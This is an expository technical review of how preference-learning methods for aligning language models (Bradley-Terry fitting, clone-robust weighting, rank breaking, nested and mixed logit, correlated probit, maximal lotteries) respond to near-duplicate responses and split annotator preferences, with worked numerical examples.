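Halpern and colleagues note that the developers of many prominent systems replace individual votes with the majority's choice for each pair before training. The fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The short answer would keep first place under this rule because it wins every contest. But when majority preferences form a cycle, adding a duplicate response can still change the winner.

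### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, formally define robustness to near-duplicate responses. They represent each response as a point, such as a text embedding, with similar responses close together. An algorithm is robust to approximate clones if, for any starting set of responses and any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$, and the two neighbors' rewards differ by at most $\delta$. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population, because otherwise the extra data that comes with a new response could itself be informative.

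They prove in Theorem 3.1 that maximum likelihood estimation with a standard penalty on large rewards is not robust in this sense. The penalty leaves the Borda order unchanged, so one population in which a duplicate changes the Borda winner is enough to prove the result. Their example has three groups of annotators, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. Response $a$ starts with an average win rate of 0.53, ahead of $b$ at 0.50 and $c$ at 0.47, counting each response's comparison with itself as a tie. Adding an exact copy of $c$ lowers $a$ to 0.51 and raises $b$ to about 0.54. Since the copy is at distance zero, the algorithm fails for every choice of $\varepsilon$.

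A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases have no obvious cutoff. Procaccia and colleagues therefore weight the responses instead. The weight $w(x)$ is the fraction of the whole response space that lies closer to $x$ than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{x\ne y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x\succ y)\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

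where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. A near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the response it resembles. In their illustration, three responses sit at corners of a unit square, and one of them has weight 0.375. After a near-duplicate appears beside it, the two together have weight 0.42, and the other two responses lose only a little. Theorem 4.1 proves that the weighted method is robust, provided that each annotator's reward changes gradually with position in the space.

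In the example with the short answer, suppose each kind of answer occupies a third of the space. The two rambling answers then share one third of the weight, and the short answer ranks first again. But the weighted method still ranks answers by average win rate. If rambling answers occupied more than 40% of the space, the method would rank the full answer first even without any duplicates. The weights therefore protect the rewards from chance differences in how many answers of each kind are sampled, but they do not guarantee that the majority's favorite ranks first.

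### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators. The simulated population had the same structure as in their proof. 40% ranked romance first, then art, then food; 30% ranked food first, then romance, then art; and 30% ranked art first, then food, then romance. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-duplicate of food, while the annotators' instructions stayed the same. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. They trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

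With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest after restaurants was added. The Borda count predicts this switch. If annotators followed their rankings perfectly, romance would win 55% of its comparisons and art 50% in the original data. With restaurants included, romance would win 50% and art 57%. Art gains from a duplicate of food because it usually beats food, while romance usually loses to it. Majority labels would not have prevented the switch, since adding restaurants gives art two majority wins and every other topic one. With the weighted method, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets.

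This result shows that the failure can occur with text and neural networks. It gives little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers chose a population in which a duplicate of the food response would change the winner. They acknowledge that ordinary answers to the prompt may not divide so sharply by topic, and they do not estimate how common near-duplicates are in real preference data. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair, but a response in a real dataset may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses before training, which would again require deciding which responses count as similar.

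### The choice of distance

The weights depend on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the response space. Procaccia and colleagues tried two boundaries in the Paris study and found the weighted method stable with both, though they note that many points in the larger space may not correspond to reasonable answers. Halpern and colleagues describe the remaining task as specifying when responses count as close.

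Two answers that differ by one digit may have nearly identical embeddings even though everyone prefers the correct one. This breaks the assumption that rewards change gradually across the embedding space, and the weighted method would treat the two answers as near-duplicates.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* examines a related problem, in which a response gets a lower reward than another even though every voter prefers it. This cannot happen if the reward model scores each response independently, because the response that everyone prefers also has the higher average win rate. The problem can arise when a model computes rewards from an embedding. In the paper's counterexamples, two responses lie very close together and all voters prefer the same one. Ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so voters' disagreements about other responses determine the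 fit and can reverse the order of these two. The problem remains for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width.

The paper also proves that choosing the comparisons differently can restore agreement with unanimous preferences. Under suitable assumptions, this works when rewards are a linear function of the embedding, the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions, and the compared responses are always the same distance apart. The fit can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits the paper with a reweighted loss that enforces both properties, but the paper's November 2026 version proves only the narrower result and attributes the reweighting against clones to Procaccia and colleagues.

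Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a more detailed embedding is not always better. A coarse embedding merges paraphrases, but also answers that people would tell apart. A finer one separates those answers but can expose cycles in the pooled preferences that no single reward can fit. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and the best level depended on the dataset.

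## Remedies and what each one requires

Xu and colleagues leave the design of corrected algorithms to future research and call for more study of query formats and of how developers process the feedback. Their one concrete suggestion is that, when a query has more than two responses, developers could turn the annotator's choice into several pairwise choices and train on those. They write that this might be more robust, "though there may be other flaws to this approach."

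### Turning one choice into several pairs

When an annotator picks one response out of three, the choice can count as two pairwise comparisons, because the winner has beaten two losers. Xu and colleagues do not test this conversion, but it fails on their own three-response example. In 100 choices, annotators pick one of the majority's responses, $y_1$ or $y_2$, 60 times, and each pick counts as one win over the minority's response, $y_3$. They pick $y_3$ only 40 times, but each pick counts as two wins, one over $y_1$ and one over $y_2$. The converted data therefore contain 80 wins for $y_3$ over the majority's responses and only 60 wins for those responses over $y_3$. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs gives $y_3$ the highest reward by $\ln(4/3)$, which is the error the conversion was supposed to remove.

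The same thing happens in general. If a response set has $n_1$ responses from $M_1$ and $n_2$ from $M_2$, a choice from $M_1$ produces $n_2$ wins over the other category, and a choice from $M_2$ produces $n_1$. Averaging over the mixed sets, $M_1$ gets the lower reward when

$$p\,\mathrm{E}[n_2] < (1-p)\,\mathrm{E}[n_1]$$

Since $n_1+n_2=k$, this is the same as $p < \mathrm{E}[n_1]/k$, and the right-hand side is the threshold $F(\zeta)$ from Proposition 4. Conversion changes only the size of the error. With sets of four and the paper's simulation settings, it reduces the reward gap in favor of the minority from 0.30 to about 0.27.

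The conversion fails because it adds no information about the losers. If annotators instead rank all three responses and break ties at random, everyone in the majority places both $y_1$ and $y_2$ above $y_3$, and everyone in the minority does the opposite. Every pair with one response from each category then splits 60 to 40, and the error disappears. Asking only for the best and worst responses would also work in the dichotomy model, because in a mixed set those two always come from different categories.

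The table compares the fitted rewards for the same population and three responses. These figures, like the ones above, are calculations from the dichotomy model and do not appear in the paper.

| Annotators give | Developer fits | Reward of $M_1$ minus reward of $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | Logit model | −0.29 |
| Best of three | Bradley-Terry, winner against each loser | −0.29 |
| Best and worst | Bradley-Terry, one pair | +0.41 |
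| Complete ranking | Bradley-Terry, all pairs | +0.41 |
| Complete ranking | Plackett-Luce model | +0.69 |

The Plackett-Luce model gets the order right but exaggerates the gap between the rewards. After a majority annotator picks $y_1$, the model counts the next pick, of $y_2$ over $y_3$, as new evidence for $M_1$, although it only repeats the same preference. With these three responses, $M_1$ would get the higher reward even if only 45% of people wanted it. So complete rankings protect the majority here only if the developer splits them into pairs.

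For InstructGPT, an early language model tuned with RLHF, OpenAI collected rankings of several responses per prompt and converted each ranking into all the pairs it contained (Tang and Feng, 2025, *Beyond Pairwise*). In the dichotomy model, this procedure avoids the reversal. It does not help when the data records only a choice of one reply from a list, as in the customer-service example, because the agent never ranks the rest. It also does not fix the problem with pairwise data in which near-duplicates change a response's average win rate.

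### When statisticians recommend the conversion

Statisticians call this conversion rank breaking. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues used it to estimate the Plackett-Luce model from full rankings in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) worked out which ways of breaking a ranking give consistent estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true value as the data grow.

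Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain which pairwise comparisons a developer can take from an incomplete ranking. A response can be compared with everything below it if every other response is known to be either above or below it, and if all those comparisons get equal weight. Using any other pair makes the estimate inconsistent in general.

For example, suppose annotators mark their two favorites out of four responses without ordering them. The marks don't show any response's exact rank, so none of the four apparent comparisons between a marked and an unmarked response is safe to use. If one response has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, the true odds that it is preferred to any one of them are 2 to 1. Counting each marked response as a win over each unmarked one gives odds of 7 to 3 instead, and more data will not correct this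 error.

A single winner has an unambiguous position, so the conversion that Xu and colleagues suggest passes the test, as do all the pairs from a complete ranking. But Khetan and Oh's results assume that the data come from a Plackett-Luce model, which satisfies IIA. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) makes the same assumption when it records the winner of a set as beating each loser. The conversion relies on IIA, so the guarantee doesn't apply when annotators' choices violate it.

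### Training on larger sets directly

Some newer methods skip the conversion. Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization extends DPO to data where annotators pick the best response, or an ordered list of the best few, from a larger set. One version keeps the logit model. For a single best choice, its loss has the same form as the one in Proposition 5, so it fails in the same way when annotators split their choices among near-duplicates.

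Their other version uses a Mallows model, which assumes one central ranking of the responses for each prompt. The probability of choosing a response shrinks by a constant factor for every response shown that ranks above it. The ratio of two responses' choice probabilities then depends on how many of the other responses shown rank between them, so the model does not satisfy Luce's condition. It still fails on the three-response example. The best-fitting central ranking minimizes the average number of responses ranked above the chosen one. That average is 0.9 if $y_3$ is ranked first and 1.1 if it is ranked last, so the model ranks the minority's response first. With the smoothed loss used in training, the order again depends on whether $p\,\mathrm{E}[n_2]$ or $(1-p)\,\mathrm{E}[n_1]$ is larger, and it reverses at the same threshold. A model therefore has to represent which responses are substitutes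 for each other, in addition to dropping IIA.

Tang and Feng's experiments do not test this problem. They generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts and used an existing reward model in place of annotators. A reward model that scores each response separately has one fixed ranking, so the vote cannot split between groups with different preferences. In this setting, larger sets seemed to help. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a Llama 3 model trained with the Mallows method on the top two of five responses won 53.0% of comparisons, against 40.2% for DPO. After adjusting for answer length, the figures were 42.0% and 41.2%, so most of the gain may reflect longer answers. DPO trained on all the pairs implied by the same top-two lists did worse, at 38.5% before the adjustment and 33.0% after.

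### Models that allow for similar responses

In several choice models from economics, similar options compete mainly with each other. The nested logit model sorts options into groups, called nests, and lets the noise be correlated within each nest. If a nest contains $n$ responses with the same reward $r$, its combined weight is $n^{\lambda}e^{r}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary logit model. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, duplicates stop adding weight, so "cat" and "feline" together count as one option.

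In the three-response example, the nested logit model fits the choices perfectly whenever

$$r(M_1)-r(M_2) = \ln\tfrac{3}{2} - \lambda\ln 2$$

The gap ranges from −0.29 to +0.41 depending on $\lambda$, and choices from this one set are not enough to determine which value is right. Adding pairwise choices from the same people is enough, because a pair with one response from each nest gives a gap of 0.41 whatever $\lambda$ is. A developer therefore needs response sets with different mixes of responses and needs to know which responses belong together. For inclusive learning, which fails because one category has more wordings, the grouping would have to cover everything the policy might write.

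Mixed logit avoids fixed groups by averaging over types of people, each with its own logit model. Xu and colleagues call this model "soft choice" and state that it satisfies IIA, which is true with a single type but not for mixtures in general. Suppose half of all people give "dog" a weight of 9 and "cat" and "feline" a weight of 1 each, while the other half give "dog" 1 and the cat words 9 each. When only "dog" and "cat" are on offer, each gets 50%. Adding "feline" leaves "dog" with 43.5% and gives the other two 28.2% each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to about 1.54, which violates IIA. As the 9s increase, the ratio approaches 2 and the mixture approaches the dichotomy model. So a class of models already in the paper can represent the preferences that the paper's algorithms get wrong, if the types can be identified from the data.

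*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) concludes that pairwise choices from anonymous annotators generally identify only the overall preference between two responses. These choices cannot show whether people disagree because of lasting differences in taste or because the query made people choose when they had no clear preference. Linking each annotator's choices would help in the dichotomy model. If a person judges two pairs, each containing one response from each category, a single logit model with a 60–40 split predicts that both choices favor the same category 52% of the time, while the dichotomy model predicts 100%.

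Real annotator types are less clear-cut. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that identifying them requires preferences over three or more responses. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), recent extensions of DPO alternate between inferring each annotator's type and tuning a separate policy for each type. Separate policies address the mixing of different tastes, but the developer must still decide which policy answers which user, or how to combine the policies.

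### Learning correlations from choices among three

The correlated probit model draws each person's private rewards for all the responses from one joint normal distribution, defined by a list of means and a matrix of covariances. It needs no nests or types. If the rewards for "cat" and "feline" have a strong positive correlation, anyone who likes one will probably like the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied what data a developer needs to estimate this model.

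Their Theorem 3.2 proves that pairwise choices are never enough to determine the model when there are three or more responses. If all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, so the data contain no information about them. If the means are unequal, each pair reveals only the difference in means relative to the spread of that difference, so a large gap with a wide spread can look the same as a small gap with a narrow one. For three responses, the model has four unknowns once the origin and scale are fixed, but pairwise choices give only three numbers.

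Asking people to pick the best of three responses gives two more independent quantities. The share who prefer $j$ to $k$, minus the share who pick $j$ from all three, is the share who rank the responses $i$, $j$, $k$ in that order. The share for every other ranking of three can be found the same way, and by Theorem 4.4 these shares determine all the means and covariances.

The amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. The researchers prove that this growth is nearly unavoidable, because every pair of responses has to appear together often enough to measure their correlation, and a thousand responses form about 500,000 pairs. Their upper bound also contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability of any ordering of three responses. Even if all six orderings are equally likely, this factor is about $5\times10^{18}$, so the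 bound is useful for showing how the data requirement grows but not for estimating how much data to collect.

Near-duplicates make $\gamma$ very small, because hardly anyone would rank "dog" between "cat" and "feline". The guarantee is therefore weakest for the responses that cause the problem. The theorems exclude exact duplicates.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a person's ranking of four items and asking it to predict the person's choice between two others. In one simulated population, all items had the same mean but were strongly correlated. The logit model and a probit model trained on pairs both had a median accuracy of 50%, while a probit model trained on best-of-three choices reached 79%. On real data, the best-of-three model had a modest advantage over the logit model, and the probit model trained on pairs did worse than the logit model, which ignores correlations.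 On the sushi dataset where every user ranked every item, the pairwise probit model had a median accuracy of 65% and the logit model 66%.

For language models, a developer would have to predict correlations from the text of the responses, because most responses appear only once or twice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried something similar with films, using embeddings from a language model. In each of the six versions of that test, the best-of-three probit model and the logit model had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

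Correlations mattered more when the task was to choose a menu of the two kinds of sushi that would please the population most. The logit model selected two kinds of tuna, which largely appeal to the same people. The correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, so more people had their favorite on the menu. Choosing several replies for a language model to suggest is a similar problem.

### Maximal lotteries

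Another approach keeps pairwise data but changes how the algorithm combines it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes replacing the single list of rewards with a voting rule that outputs probabilities. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

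$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\,M_{ab}\,\pi'(b) \ge 0$$

No rival policy can expect to win more votes than it loses against $\pi$. If one response beats every other by a majority, $\pi$ gives it all the probability. If three responses beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a third. The paper proves that Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a policy to do at least as well as any opponent in head-to-head comparisons, targets the same solution.

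This addresses the failure in which near-duplicates change the Borda winner. In the earlier example with short, full and rambling answers, the short answer beats each of the others by 70 to 30, so it keeps all the probability however many rambling answers the data include.

In the *Jackpot!* experiment, a small Gemma 2 model had to name its favorite color, and three of the five simulated voters ranked blue first. Adding green as a third option reversed the RLHF policy's choice, but the policy trained to approximate a maximal lottery gave blue nearly all the probability with or without green. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, the maximal-lottery policy chose each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy settled on one. The training used the simulated voters' preferences directly, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when a developer must estimate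 preferences over long responses.

Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of Arrow's condition but not Luce's. The collective preference between two lotteries over a given set of responses depends only on people's preferences among lotteries over that set. The probabilities in the winning lottery can still change when a response is added. If A beats B, A gets all the probability. If a response C is then added that beats A and loses to B, and all three margins are equal, each response gets a third. The color experiment could not show this because blue beat both rivals. Maximal lotteries violate Luce's condition for a good reason. If a duplicate of A is added to this cycle, the two copies share A's third, while B and C keep theirs.

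The method needs reliable pairwise preferences, so it does not fix the problem when people choose from larger sets. If a developer converts the three-response example into pairs by counting each choice as a win over each of the other responses, $y_3$ appears to beat both majority responses by 4 to 3, and the maximal lottery selects it every time. The method also does not meet the goal of inclusive learning, since a 60% majority determines all of the output instead of 60% of it.

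A maximal lottery also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer one response, with a reward of 1 against 0.5 for the alternative. The other 10% find that response offensive, with a reward of −10 against 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it wins 56% of comparisons, so a maximal lottery would always choose it, even though its average reward is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.
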